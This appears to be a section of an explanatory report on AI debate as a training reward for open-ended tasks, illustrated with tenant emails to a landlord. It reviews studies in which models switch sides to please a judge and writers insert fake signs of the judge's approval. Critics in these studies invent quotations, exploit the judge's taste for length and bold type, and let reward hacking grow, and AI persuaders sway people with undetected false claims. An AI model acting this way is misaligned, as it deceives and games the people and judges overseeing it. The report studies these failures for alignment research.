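The models took sides much more often as judges than when they answered directly, and Radharapu and colleagues conclude that debate doesn't preserve neutrality. On matters of taste, every model still declared more ties after a debate than when it simply chose between two written cases. But on one set of moral dilemmas, GPT-4o was neutral less often after a debate (30.2%) than when choosing between cases (38.8%) or answering directly (83.7%). These models are much less capable than those of 2026, so the exact rates may no longer hold.

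The judges' instructions may explain part of the result. Radharapu and colleagues asked them to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and depth, which are written principles about the quality of a response, not about a particular user. The judges' explanations focused on reasoning and presentation, and when they scored the two cases separately, the scores differed by an average of only 1.13 points out of 10. With cases that close, judges could easily choose based on the writing.

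The options offered to a model also affect its answers. When GPT-4o judged who was in the wrong in a set of personal stories, it gave neutral answers to 73% of them if "neutral" was an explicit choice, but to only 21% if it wasn't. A judge comparing landlord emails should therefore be able to answer "this depends on the tenant". That would be more useful than a plain tie, because it identifies what the assistant should ask.

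Some verdicts also revealed the models' preferences. The judges recommended watching sport on television because it is convenient, for example, and often chose to save more lives in moral dilemmas. Replacing the debaters with other models barely changed how often each judge declared a tie. Radharapu and colleagues take this as a sign that judges keep their initial views whatever the debaters say. But this evidence is limited, because a judge could change its verdict on many questions and still declare the same number of ties.

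Neutrality is not always the right response. Radharapu and colleagues acknowledge that developers may want models to take a position on some disputed questions. A personal request can also have a clear answer when the public question doesn't. People disagree about whether a few close friends are better than a large social circle, but a particular user may know which they want.

### Panels

Developers could use several judges if one judge's tastes are too influential. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* suggests combining their views through majority votes, discussion or a structured method such as Delphi, in which experts revise their estimates after seeing one another's. It cites Condorcet's jury theorem, under which a majority vote can be more accurate than the individual judges. If each judge is independently right 60% of the time, a majority vote among three is right about 65% of the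 time, and among 101 about 98%. But if each is right 40% of the time, a majority vote among 101 is right about 2% of the time.

The theorem assumes that the judges are trying to find the same correct answer. Suppose instead that 60% of tenants would send the friendly draft, and a developer asks 101 of them which draft they would send. The panel will choose the friendly draft about 98% of the time, but that draft suits only 60% of tenants. A larger panel makes the verdict more predictable but no more likely to suit the person who asked.

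The panel must also decide what to vote on. Suppose three panellists agree to recommend the firm draft only if the landlord has read the earlier emails and the lease is safe.

| Panellist | Has the landlord read the emails? | Is the lease safe? | Send the firm draft? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | Yes | No | No |
| 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

A majority of the panel accepts each condition for sending the firm draft, but a majority also votes against sending it, even though every panellist is consistent. This matters in debate because the argument often narrows to a single disputed claim. The firm draft wins if the panel votes on each claim and loses if it votes on the drafts.

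Irving raised this problem on the Future of Life Institute podcast. If people vote on every debate, the combined verdicts may be irrational in this way. Developers could instead hold the vote after each person has reached reflective equilibrium. But Irving fears that reflection could lead some people to disastrous conclusions. He expects the solution to combine the two approaches, but he doesn't know how.

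Deliberation offers more than a count of existing opinions. Jan Leike, then head of alignment at OpenAI, proposed in 2023 that small groups of ordinary citizens discuss questions about values with AI help. Developers would train a model on records of these discussions to simulate similar ones on new questions. People who have to explain themselves may notice facts they had missed, and a representative group can include people who are not in the usual pool of raters. In the university example, a low-income student could explain to the others what the Pell Grant pays for, which anonymous votes would not convey.

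Simulated panels would need careful checking, however. Where Radharapu and colleagues could compare models with people, the model judges with the most consistent positions matched the spread of human answers least well. A simulated panel with the same flaw might show agreement that a real panel would not have reached.

Even a real panel is a poor judge of most personal requests. It can't meet every time someone needs an email, and the tenant may not want strangers to read about their finances or their family. Its members won't have to deal with the landlord afterwards. A panel is better suited to setting general rules, especially for requests that affect someone else. An email that exaggerates a child's illness might get the heating repaired sooner, but the landlord has an interest in not being deceived. A panel could reasonably decide whether an assistant should write such an email, but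 it has much less claim to decide how much of the landlord's goodwill the tenant should give up for a faster repair.

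## How debaters learn the judge's tastes

A debater's reward depends only on the judge's verdict. One debater may win by finding a mistake in the rival draft, and another because the judge likes short, blunt sentences. Both receive the same reward, so training strengthens both habits. Suppose a model is trained on thousands of debates over tenants' emails to their landlords, and the raters like bluntness. Blunt emails win slightly more often, so the model gradually becomes blunter until it writes blunt emails for every tenant, including those who would have preferred something gentler. This can happen even if no debater says anything false.

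Debate offers a defence against this that ordinary training from comparisons lacks. If Draft A is winning for an irrelevant reason, the opponent gains by pointing it out. Suppose a rater likes Draft A because it is full of legal-sounding phrases. The opponent can explain that these phrases have no legal effect. If the rater then discounts them, the opponent is more likely to win, and a debater that expects this objection has less reason to use the phrases.

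The defence works only if the judge is willing to give up the influence that the opponent points out. The rater who fell for the legal phrases will probably be glad of the correction, because the phrases exploited an error, meaning an influence on the verdict that the judge would disown once someone pointed it out. But another rater may prefer Draft A because it is blunt and, when the opponent points this out, reply that emails ought to be blunt. This preference is a taste, meaning an influence that the judge would stand by on reflection but the user does not share, so exposing it does not help the opponent.

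An opponent could find out which of the two is at work by rewriting Draft A without the feature and asking the judge to compare the versions. The first rater would see that the email loses nothing without the legal phrases, while the second would miss the bluntness.

### A model of the verdict

Adding a term for style to the Bradley-Terry formula shows how much an objection can achieve:

$$P(\text{A wins}) = \sigma(\Delta q + k\,\Delta s)$$

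Here $\Delta q$ is Draft A's lead in quality, where quality covers everything the judge and the tenant agree on. $\Delta s$ is its lead in a style the judge likes, and $k$ is the weight of style in the verdict relative to a weight of 1 for quality. Suppose $k$ is 0.8 and Draft A is 0.5 worse in quality but 1 better in style.

| What happens in the debate | Weight on style | Log-odds | Draft A wins |
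|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody mentions the style | 0.8 | 0.3 | 57% |
| The opponent exposes an error, and the judge halves its weight | 0.4 | −0.1 | 48% |
| The opponent exposes an error, and the judge ignores it completely | 0 | −0.5 | 38% |
| The opponent exposes a taste | 0.8 | 0.3 | 57% |

The drop from 57% to 48% is small, but it changes what the debaters learn. At 57%, sacrificing quality for style wins more often than it loses, so training encourages it, whereas at 48% the plainer and better draft has a slight advantage. The objection has this effect if it brings the judge's weight on style below 0.5, even if the judge still gives style some weight. If the judge keeps favoring the style after hearing the objection, training continues to reward the worse draft however well the opponent argues.

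Even an error can survive if debaters give up nothing by exploiting it. In the example, Draft A gave up some quality to gain its style. Suppose instead that a debater can add legal phrases without making the email worse in other respects. Both debaters will add them, and each will win half the time. If one returns to a plain draft and exposes the other's phrases, the judge only halves the weight it gives them, so the plain draft wins just 40% of the time. Neither debater then has a reason to mention the phrases, although the judge would disown their influence. We can't detect the problem from the win rates either, because both debaters exploit it equally.

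If a developer asks the rater which draft the tenant would prefer, some of the rater's own tastes become errors that an opponent can correct. The rater's love of blunt emails no longer matters, and an opponent can win by quoting a message in which the tenant asked for something softer. But if there is only a one-line request about broken heating to go on, the rater may assume that the tenant likes blunt emails too.

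### Debates before a judge with known views

*AI Debaters are More Persuasive* tested whether models adapt to a judge when a question has no answer key. The researchers collected 250 moral scenarios and 50 contested questions of opinion, such as whether artificial general intelligence is a threat to humanity. They asked OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash for their own views, five times per question and then again in different words. They dropped every question on which any model's view changed with the wording, which left 145.

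They then described a judge who would probably disagree with the model. In one scenario, the model had put duty above retribution, so they described a vindictive person inclined toward vigilante justice. The model read the description and chose which side to defend.

All four models rarely abandoned their earlier view without such a description, but did so much more often after reading one. The difference was statistically significant in both debate and consultancy (p < 0.0001). Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash switched more often in consultancy, where nobody would argue back, but the two OpenAI models switched more often in debate. The prospect of an opponent therefore did not reliably discourage models from choosing the side the judge seemed to favour.

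The switching is less surprising given that the researchers had told the models their goal was to convince the judge. They didn't train the models, but training debaters on the judge's verdicts would give them much the same goal.

The actual judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, never received the description. The researchers told it to be analytical and objective so that assigned beliefs wouldn't affect its verdicts. The experiment shows that models will choose a side to please a judge, but it can't show whether this wins debates, though a vindictive judge might have rewarded them for switching sides.

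#### Which side won

Every model was more persuasive to this judge when it defended its own earlier view than when it argued against it, and the same pattern appeared in consultancy. In each debate, both sides spoke three times, with up to about 200 words per turn. The researchers measured persuasiveness on the Elo scale used in chess, where a 100-point lead means an expected win rate of 64%. They gave each model one rating for debates in which it argued for its own view and another for debates in which it argued against it.

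The researchers interpret this as support for debate's central claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, if lying means defending something one doesn't believe. But another possible explanation is that the debaters and the judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, shared many views. In one scenario, a criminal court judge is offered a large sum to let a guilty defendant go. If the debaters and Haiku all think accepting is wrong, a model that has to defend taking the bribe has the harder task whether or not sincerity helps.

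The verdicts fit this explanation. On a typical question, Haiku chose the same side in 84.5% of its verdicts when the debaters spoke simultaneously, 85.9% when they took turns, and 77.7% in consultancy, even though different models argued for that side. The researchers suggest that the judge's prior beliefs played a substantial role. If so, debaters trained with Haiku as the judge would learn to defend whatever Haiku already believed. This would reward true answers to factual questions whenever Haiku was right, but on questions about values it would teach the debaters Haiku's tastes.

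The debaters' skill also affected who won. In simultaneous debates, o3 won 80% of the time against Gemini 2.0 Flash, 69% against GPT-4o and 61% against Claude Sonnet 4, even though each pair argued both sides of every question. The significance tests left out ties, so they cover only the questions on which it mattered who was arguing. On those questions, the advice a user received would have depended on which side had the better debater.

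#### The second speaker and the better argument

When the debaters took turns, the judge favoured whoever spoke second. The second speaker could read the first speaker's argument before replying and had the last word. Each pair of models held 290 such debates, so an unbiased judge would have given the second speaker about 145 wins. In five of the six pairs, the second speaker won far more often than chance could explain. Part of this advantage may come from better-informed arguments, but few judges would defend favouring a draft because its advocate spoke last. Developers can remove this error by having both sides speak at once.

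Debaters won more often with arguments for their own view, even though another model rated their arguments against it more highly. The model, GPT-5-chat, compared arguments that the same debater had made on both sides of the same question. It preferred the arguments against the debater's own view for relevance, clarity and use of evidence (p < 0.0001 for each), and found them slightly more aggressive. The researchers speculate that arguing for something one doesn't believe takes more effort and so produces more elaborate arguments, though they doubt how far this carries over from people to AI.

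This shows how much the reward depends on the judge's criteria. It isn't necessarily a failure of debate, since an eloquent case for taking a bribe ought to lose. But if Haiku had judged the debates on clarity and evidence, as GPT-5-chat did, training would have favoured arguments for positions that the models had rejected.

### How style sways model judges

Model judges also have preferences about formatting. *Judging the Judges* (2026) gave five models pairs of responses with identical content, one in plain prose and the other in markdown, which adds headings, bullet points and bold type. Four of the five strongly preferred markdown. On a sample of 30 pairs, those four chose it between 73% and 97% of the time, while two people chose it 57% of the time on average. Thirty pairs and two people are weak evidence of what readers want. Still, few tenants would want to send their landlord an email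 full of headings and bullet points, and debaters trained with these judges would have a reason to write one.

Newer model judges are less swayed by the order of answers. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, gave seven model judges twelve tests that added irrelevant cues to pairs of answers or changed how the answers appeared. They counted how many verdicts changed, then subtracted the number that changed when they sent the same prompt again. After this subtraction, swapping the order of the answers changed 21 and 37 of every 100 verdicts for two older judges, but at most 6 for the five models of 2026. The second speaker in a debate may still have an advantage, because that speaker can respond to the first, and swapping two finished answers doesn't test this.

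The newer judges still reacted to emotional tone. GPT-3.5 Turbo had rewarded padding, but all five 2026 judges penalized it, even when the padded answer was better. A debater would therefore learn to pad its drafts for GPT-3.5 Turbo and shorten them for the newer judges, regardless of the length the tenant wanted.

Lukassen and colleagues ran the same tests on eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each allowed answer without writing any text and cost far less than ordinary model judges. When GPT-4-Turbo rewrote the better of two answers to a maths or science question in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone, a typical typed decision model's accuracy fell from 99% to 42%. The rewriting may also have made the answers less clear, so tone may not explain the whole drop.

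These tests also show that a model can still respond to an influence it has been warned about, so an opponent's objection may reduce an error without removing it. The researchers told every judge to ignore the order and length of the answers, yet all eight typed decision models favoured answers in a particular position. Asking a judge twice, once with the answers in each order, and averaging its two probabilities removes the effect of order more reliably than another warning would.

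Style matters most when the judge is nearly undecided. In most of the tests, the typed decision models reversed 30% of the verdicts they had given a probability below 0.6, but only 3% of those above 0.9. Similarly, in the logistic model, a lead of 1 in style raises a draft's chance of winning from 50% to 69% if the two drafts are equally good, but only from 5% to 10% if the draft is 3 behind in quality. A debater can therefore gain the most from style when both drafts are competent, as they usually will be when one assistant writes both.

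Using several model judges may not help much. Typed decision models changed their verdicts on largely the same prompts that misled the 2026 model judges, so a debater may learn one trick that works on an entire panel. In several tests, a cue also moved a typical typed decision model's probability by more than 0.10 without changing its choice on about a fifth of the prompts. A debater rewarded on that probability would still benefit.

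Whether a judge is wrong to react to tone depends on the task. An angry tone is irrelevant to whether a maths answer is right, but it matters a great deal in an email to a landlord. A judge who marks down an angry email may be following their own taste, or may have correctly understood what the tenant wants. Lukassen and colleagues warn that their results may not carry over to tasks without a reference answer, where verdicts may depend more on tone and style.

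In *Debatable Intelligence*, Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues (2025) had 23 models rate 631 debate speeches, each already rated by 15 people. The best model judges agreed well with people about which speeches were better, though they gave lower scores overall. Five of them then rated new speeches by GPT-4.1 above speeches by expert human debaters. Presentation may also explain part of this preference.

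The researchers had no human ratings of the new speeches, so people might have disagreed with the judges. GPT-4.1 wrote in neat paragraphs, with an opening, three arguments and a summary, while the experts' speeches were transcripts of recordings. Sternlicht and colleagues suspect that the judges' preference for this structured style contributed to the result. A debater can learn to use that structure even if its arguments don't improve.

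### What persuades people

Human judges can also reward something other than a good case. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), AI models and human experts tried to change people's minds on ten questions of British policy through text conversations. Participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. Elite competitive debaters, including four world champions, raised agreement by 8.3 points more than a conversation about a neutral topic did. The AI models raised it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

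The debaters had chosen the policies themselves, had spent about eight paid hours on research and could earn bonuses for persuading people. Forty-three of them later returned for two four-hour sessions with a tool that showed what the AI would have said in their place. The sessions narrowed the gap but did not close it.

The AI's advantage seems to have come from how much information it could provide. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to messages of human length at human speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The limit also cut its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12.

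Across the groups of persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, while the number of *accurate* claims accounted for only 75%. Participants were also poor at noticing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up.

None of these conversations had an opponent, so they resemble consultancy more than debate. An opponent could have pointed out the false claims, and people who learned that they had believed a false claim would presumably not want it to have influenced them. Debate also limits the length of each statement, which removes much of the advantage the AI had here. But a debater can usually make a false claim in fewer words than an opponent needs to refute it, so a judge who is impressed by the number of claims still gives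 debaters a reason to add more. If the claims are true, the judge may not think it a mistake to be swayed by their number. Some people like a thorough case, while a tenant may want one good reason and an email the landlord will read to the end.

Warmth seems to have mattered less than information. Limiting the AI's messages lowered participants' ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned by about 12 points each, but lowered their ratings of how well it had understood them by only about 7. Human persuaders who said they relied mainly on stories, their partner's values or careful listening did no better than those who relied on facts. These comparisons don't test flattery directly, because the persuaders argued for a fixed position, whereas a debater can choose its position and may flatter a judge simply by agreeing with them.

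Among participants who answered again five to ten months later, the AI's persuasive effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. People might have forgotten good arguments as well as bad ones, so the decline doesn't prove that they had been misled. But it does mean a verdict given right after a debate can be a poor guide to what the judge will think later. For a choice the user has to live with, such as whether to threaten the landlord with legal action, it would be worth asking the user again the next day.

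The effect also extended to donations in a separate experiment, where participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral conversation, talking to a professional canvasser raised the average donation by 6.6 pence, and talking to an AI raised it by 21.3 pence. The participants chose freely, but nobody asked them whether they would have endorsed what persuaded them.

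### When tailoring is good service

A debater should learn what the judge likes if the judge is the user and the user stands by the preference. Suppose the tenant is the judge and, after hearing every objection, still gives the style of Draft A a weight of 0.8. Draft A is 0.5 worse in other respects, so for this tenant it is the better email by 0.3. If the tenant doesn't care about the style and only a rater likes it, Draft A is worse by 0.5. The judge chooses Draft A 57% of the time in either case, so a developer can't tell from the verdict alone whether the debater served the user or the rater.

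Even when the tenant is both judge and user, their preference isn't a good enough guide if they would disown it. An angry tenant may love a draft that insults the landlord but soon regret sending it, so an opposing debater helps the tenant by pointing out that anger is driving the choice.

Tailoring also must not change the facts. A tenant who likes warm emails should get a warm one. But if they wrongly believe that they can stop paying rent until the heating works, they may like an email that says so, and they could lose the flat by sending it. They would not want that email if they knew the law, so they are mistaken to like it, even though they are the user.

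A debater might defend the friendly draft of a tenant's email because the tenant's messages show that they dislike confrontation. This is much like what the models did when they read about a vindictive judge and changed sides, since in both cases the debater chooses the position that a description of a person seems to favour. But the tenant's debater is serving the user, because the description is of the person who will send the email and the opponent can check it against what that person wrote.

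## What happens when debate verdicts become the training reward

Most of the evidence so far about what debaters learn comes from models that weren't trained to win debates. Kenton and colleagues trained debaters to win on maths problems similar to those in American school competitions, so they could track how tactics and accuracy changed together. The same training loop could run on open-ended requests such as landlord emails, but nobody could check the answers.

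### One training step

Kenton and colleagues train a single model to play both sides. One step works like this:

1. As the writer, the model reads a problem, reasons privately and produces a solution that the others can read.
2. With a different prompt, the same model acts as the critic. It reads the solution, reasons privately and writes a critique.
3. In some versions, the writer then replies to the critique.
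4. The judge reads everything except the private reasoning and casts eight votes on the writer's final answer.
5. The two sides divide the reward in proportion to the votes. Critiques and replies that exceed a word limit lose some of theirs.
6. The training algorithm adjusts the model so that well-rewarded responses become more likely. The judge never changes.

A single verdict doesn't show which turn led to it. The researchers therefore pick one turn at random, generate the debate up to that point once, and have the model write several alternatives for that turn. They continue the debate from each alternative to a verdict, but train only on the chosen turn. Suppose that turn is the critique of Draft A, the firm email, and the draft keeps 6, 5, 5 and 2 of the eight votes against four different critiques. Each critique earns the share of votes the draft loses, so the rewards are 0.25, 0.375,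 0.375 and 0.75, with an average of 0.44. A typical algorithm would make the fourth critique more likely, because its reward is 0.31 above the average, and the other three less likely.

### What the critic changed

The debaters were a model in the class of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Working alone, the judge solved 66.7% of the problems held back for testing. The debaters started slightly below that level and soon passed it, which imitates people supervising a model that has become more capable than they are. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure the results, except in one comparison run where a program rewarded the model for matching them.

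| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on held-out problems |
|---|---|
| Judge reads the solution alone | 72.6% |
| Judge reads the solution and a critique | 74.7% |
| Program checks the answer | 77.3% |

Adding the critic closed about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the answer checker, a small gain of two percentage points. The larger difference came after accuracy peaked. Without a critic, the writer's accuracy fell while its reward kept rising, but with one, accuracy stayed near its highest level. This matters for tasks like writing emails, where a developer can't track accuracy and so can't tell when to stop training.

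The researchers also tracked whether the judge could still tell right solutions from wrong ones. Accuracy is a poor measure of this when most solutions are right, so they used the Matthews correlation coefficient:

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{ab - cd}{\sqrt{(a+c)(a+d)(b+c)(b+d)}}$$

Here $a$ is the number of right solutions the judge accepts, $b$ the wrong ones it rejects, $c$ the wrong ones it accepts and $d$ the right ones it rejects. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge that guesses scores about 0. Suppose that 75 of 100 solutions are right, and the judge accepts 74 of the right ones and 24 of the 25 wrong ones. Its verdicts are right 75% of the time, but its coefficient is only 0.08 because it accepts nearly everything. In the experiment, the coefficient fell steadily without a critic and stayed stable for much longer with one.

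Part of that stability may come from slower training, since the debate runs used a quarter of the learning rate and only half of each batch trained the writer. But slower training alone would not obviously explain the higher peak.

Without a critic, the writer learned to insert remarks that imitated the judge having already ruled in its favour. About 90% of its solutions contained such remarks by the time training was 30% complete. The judge's written evaluations meanwhile shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic, the writer did not develop these habits, although it still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed.

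Less reassuringly, the critic rarely admitted that a solution was right by the end of training, though it often had early on. It pointed out steps that the writer really had skipped, but also trivial ambiguities, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. Its prompt told it to be an "Honest Broker" and confirm correct solutions, but a prompt asking for the strongest case against every solution led to the same behaviour. Training also overrode a prompt telling the writer to give wrong answers, and the writer reached a similar peak accuracy to before. That is welcome when the judge rewards the right thing, but a prompt telling debaters to respect the tenant's priorities would probably lose its effect too if the verdicts rewarded something else.

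### When the critic exploits the judge

In early runs without a word limit, the critiques kept getting longer, and the critic won on almost every problem because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues fixed this with limits of 50, 100 or 150 words. They think debaters will probably learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them in some similar way. But a critic may need more than 150 words to explain a subtle error. At the 150-word limit, the critic was already using bold type and emphatic language, though the writer's accuracy did not fall.

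The researchers then weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its responses to under 50 words. The critic began to invent quotations and falsely claim that the writer had misread the problem, and the judge often believed it. Letting the writer reply raised accuracy under the weakened judge to nearly the level reached by training under the normal judge with a critique alone. Accuracy improved even though the writer's replies included passages in capital letters and accusations against the critic. With the normal judge, replies made no difference.

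Kenton and colleagues contrast their findings with a concurrent experiment in which another team trained debaters based on Qwen3-30B-A3B, with a weaker model as the judge. The solutions also became more accurate in that experiment, but the critic learned to mislead the judge with spurious objections, and reward hacking grew worse. The Qwen model could solve most of that team's easier problems before training, which would leave a critic few real errors to find. A critic of a competent email would be in the same position, and could win only by exaggerating small faults or appealing to what the judge likes.

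The ability to exploit a judge also seems to carry over to new questions more easily than skill does. When Kenton and colleagues cut the training set to a fifth of its size, the model trained with the answer checker did much worse on new problems than on the ones it had practised. The gap was smaller for the model trained to convince the judge. The researchers suggest that a judge's weaknesses are much the same on every problem, while each problem needs somewhat different mathematics. A model could therefore learn from a few requests that a judge likes blunt emails, and then write blunt emails for everyone.

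One of their failed experiments is relevant to choosing between drafts. They showed the judge two solutions at a time, with no critic, and rewarded whichever it preferred. They hoped that seeing a correct solution would help the judge spot the faults in an incorrect one. Instead, the model learned to exploit this judge faster than it exploited a judge that saw only one solution, because the judge's preferences depended on more than correctness. The test was preliminary, and neither side could argue. But it suggests that direct comparison alone doesn't protect the judge from being exploited, even though comparing two emails is easier than scoring one.

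### Whether the critic needs training

Training both sides is expensive and may be unnecessary if an ordinary critic is good enough. The research group Arcadia Alignment examined this in *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* (2026) by imitating the effect of training without changing any model. For each question, its researchers generated 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 replies to each critique. A weaker judge scored the results.

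Training makes high-scoring solutions more likely. The researchers imitated this by drawing $n$ solutions at random, with repeats allowed, and keeping the one the judge scored highest. If $N$ solutions are ranked from 1 for the worst to $N$ for the best, the solution with rank $k$ is kept with probability

$$P(k) = \left(\frac{k}{N}\right)^n - \left(\frac{k-1}{N}\right)^n$$

With 50 solutions, the judge's favourite has a 2% chance of being chosen when $n$ is 1 and an 18% chance when $n$ is 10. The critic chooses in the same way, except that it keeps the critique that lowers the solution's score the most. A solution's value to the writer is its score after that critique. Because the writer and the critic have separate values of $n$, the researchers could strengthen one without changing the other.

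The experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.6 for both debaters and Qwen3.6-35B as the main judge, on programming tasks, visual puzzles and formal proofs. On the programming tasks, choosing solutions by the judge's score alone produced more convincing but less accurate solutions. Adding a critique reversed the loss of accuracy. Strengthening the critic had no further measurable effect on any of the three kinds of task. A reply from the writer raised accuracy on programming and puzzles but lowered it on proofs, where giving the writer more thinking time helped more than debate did.

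This seems to conflict with preliminary runs by Kenton and colleagues, in which training with an untrained critic did no better than training without a critic. But the two methods put different pressure on the critic. Arcadia Alignment's method selects, one question at a time, among solutions that the original model would sometimes have written. Real training can teach a model a trick that works on every question, such as imitating the judge, and an untrained critic may never learn to point it out. Arcadia Alignment's imitation of training also cost about $500 per question, so the main experiment covered only 28 questions, and the researchers say they could not have detected a small benefit from a stronger critic.

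### When a critic helps the judge

Elasky and colleagues studied the verdicts without training on them. They asked whether a judge labels a stronger model's answers more accurately after reading a debate than after reading a consultancy, in which the stronger model defends its answer unopposed. They scored the judge by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers.

| Debater and judge | Task | Gain from debate, in points | Judge checks claims in consultancy | Judge checks claims in debate |
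|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

Debate helped in the first three pairings and made no significant difference in the other two. With a simpler prompt, the gain in the first row fell to 7.3 points but remained significant. The last two columns show how often the judge worked through the problem itself in a reviewed set of correct verdicts.

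In the successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of merely summarising them. In the last two pairings, the critic was only about as good as the judge, so it had nothing to add, and the judges checked less once a critic had spoken. In all five pairings, the critic's model was better at checking answers than at producing them, so that alone was not enough for success. Elasky and colleagues treat the two conditions for success as a hypothesis that other pairings could overturn, because there were only five pairings and the strongest models were among the successes.

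Where debate helped, it mainly reduced the rate at which judges approved wrong answers, by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points. That is valuable for training because a mistaken approval teaches the model to repeat a flawed answer, while a mistaken rejection only withholds a reward. Later speeches added almost nothing, since judges in the three successful pairings gave the same verdict with or without the rebuttals 94% to 99% of the time.

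Rebuttals may matter most when the judge can't reason about a critique for itself. They helped Kenton and colleagues' weakened judge, and they helped on two of Arcadia Alignment's three kinds of task, where the judge had to answer in one word, without reasoning. They didn't help judges that could already check the critique, but they also didn't help Elasky and colleagues' two weakest judges.

### A better classifier of what?

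It is clear what it means for a critic to classify answers to a maths problem better than the judge does, but for an email, someone has to decide which draft counts as right. One possible standard is the draft this tenant would choose after hearing the relevant facts. A critic would then classify drafts better than the judge if it predicted that choice more often.

Suppose 100 tenants send the same one-line request about their heating, and the firm draft is right for 60 of them. A judge who knows only this will choose the firm draft every time and be right 60 times. A critic that has read only the request can't do better, however capable it is. If the critic has also read the tenants' earlier messages, the extra information about them may let it be right for 80, and a judge who checks the messages it quotes could gain up to 20 correct verdicts.

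A different standard can reverse the result. Suppose a rater prefers the firm draft for 90 of these requests. A critic that always supports the firm draft will match the rater 90% of the time but the tenants only 60%. A developer who selects critics by how well they match the rater will prefer this one to the critic that is right for 80 tenants, unless that critic matches the rater more than 90% of the time. An audit of whether "the critic beats the judge" is therefore of little use until the developer has decided whether to measure accuracy against the rater's choices or the tenants'.

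The second condition, that the judge must check claims, is easier to meet for some criticisms than for others. The judge can look up a law or read an old message. But if the critic says that an email sounds cold, even a conscientious judge can only reread the email and consult its own reaction. The claim should be checked against the tenant's taste, which may be different.

### Attempts on open-ended tasks

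All these experiments used tasks with checkable answers. As of October 2026, no published experiment appears to have trained a model on debate verdicts about writing, summaries, advice or following instructions. A few projects have tried parts of the idea.

*Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) trained models on maths to improve their answers after reading one another's, then tested them on other tasks. They improved clearly on multiple-choice questions about common sense and on a dataset of people's preferences between responses, and more modestly on news summaries. The paper concludes that open-ended writing may need debate training on similar tasks. But its models revise their answers together, so the results are weak evidence of what models would learn by competing for a verdict.

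The closest use of criticism as a reward for writing is *RLAC* (2025), which trained models to write short biographies. A critic picks out one claim in the writer's biography that is probably wrong, and an outside program checks it against Wikipedia. If the claim is wrong, the critic receives 1 and the writer 0. Otherwise the rewards are reversed. The critic can't win through length or tone because there is no judge to persuade.

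For eight-sentence biographies by the model Qwen3-8B, this raised the share of facts that were correct from 65.3% to 88.9%. Checking every fact during training achieved 86.7%, with 5.7 times as many checks, and an ordinary reward model achieved 72.3%. Two variations tested which parts of the method mattered, this time with a smaller model that began at 61.9%:

- **The critic stopped learning.** The share of correct facts rose to 82.5%, slightly above the 81.7% from a critic that kept learning. But the writer achieved this by saying less. Its biographies contained 17.8 correct facts on average, compared with 21.6.
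- **The program gave random answers.** The share of correct facts fell to 60.7%, below where the model had started.

A critic helps a writer only if there is a reliable way to tell whether the criticism is right. Much of an email can be checked only against a person's or a model's preference. A rater's taste is also systematic, so it would push every draft the same way.

The method also assumes that a good output meets every requirement. If $R(s,a,c)$ is 1 when output $a$ meets requirement $c$ of task $s$, and 0 when it doesn't, the output's quality is

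$$\min_{c} R(s,a,c)$$

which is 1 only if the critic can't find a single failure. That works for biographies, since no true fact rules out another. But "press the landlord for a quick repair" and "risk no goodwill" may conflict. If no email can satisfy both, the critic can always win, every draft receives 0, and the writer has nothing to learn from. An opponent in a debate about emails would have to show that a fault outweighs the draft's advantages, which again requires the tenant's priorities.

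In *From RLVR to RLSVR*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) turn the task into a guessing game so that no one has to judge quality. Several players summarize the same document, but one of them, the spy, has received a version with important passages hidden. Everyone reads all the summaries and votes on who the spy is. Voters earn a reward for guessing correctly, and writers do better when they attract less suspicion. Votes can be scored exactly because the spy's identity is known. With Qwen3-8B, Wang and colleagues report win rates of 75.4% for summaries and 77.3% for creative writing, well above earlier self-play methods.

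Players don't argue in this game, which rewards writing that shows the player had all the information. A firm email and a friendly one can both show that, so the game can't be used to choose between them. It might still be useful for personal requests if the spy were the player who hadn't seen the tenant's earlier messages. Writers would then be rewarded for emails that clearly fit this tenant, and voters would learn to recognise generic ones.

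### A fixed list or a free opponent

A more common approach to open-ended tasks is to reward a model with a rubric, a list of criteria for one particular request. A judge marks each criterion as met or not, and the reward is the weighted share that the response meets:

$$R = \frac{\sum_k w_k s_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

Here $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, and $s_k$ is 1 if the response meets it and 0 if not. A rubric for the landlord email might give 3 points for citing the law correctly, 3 for saying how long the heating has been off, 2 for naming a date and 2 for a warm tone. If the firm draft meets the first three criteria, it scores 0.8. If the friendly draft meets the second and the last, it scores 0.5. Raising the weight on warmth to 8 changes the firm draft's score to 0.50 and the friendly draft's to 0.69. The tenant can read and change the rubric before anyone judges a draft, so their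 priorities have a definite place in the reward.

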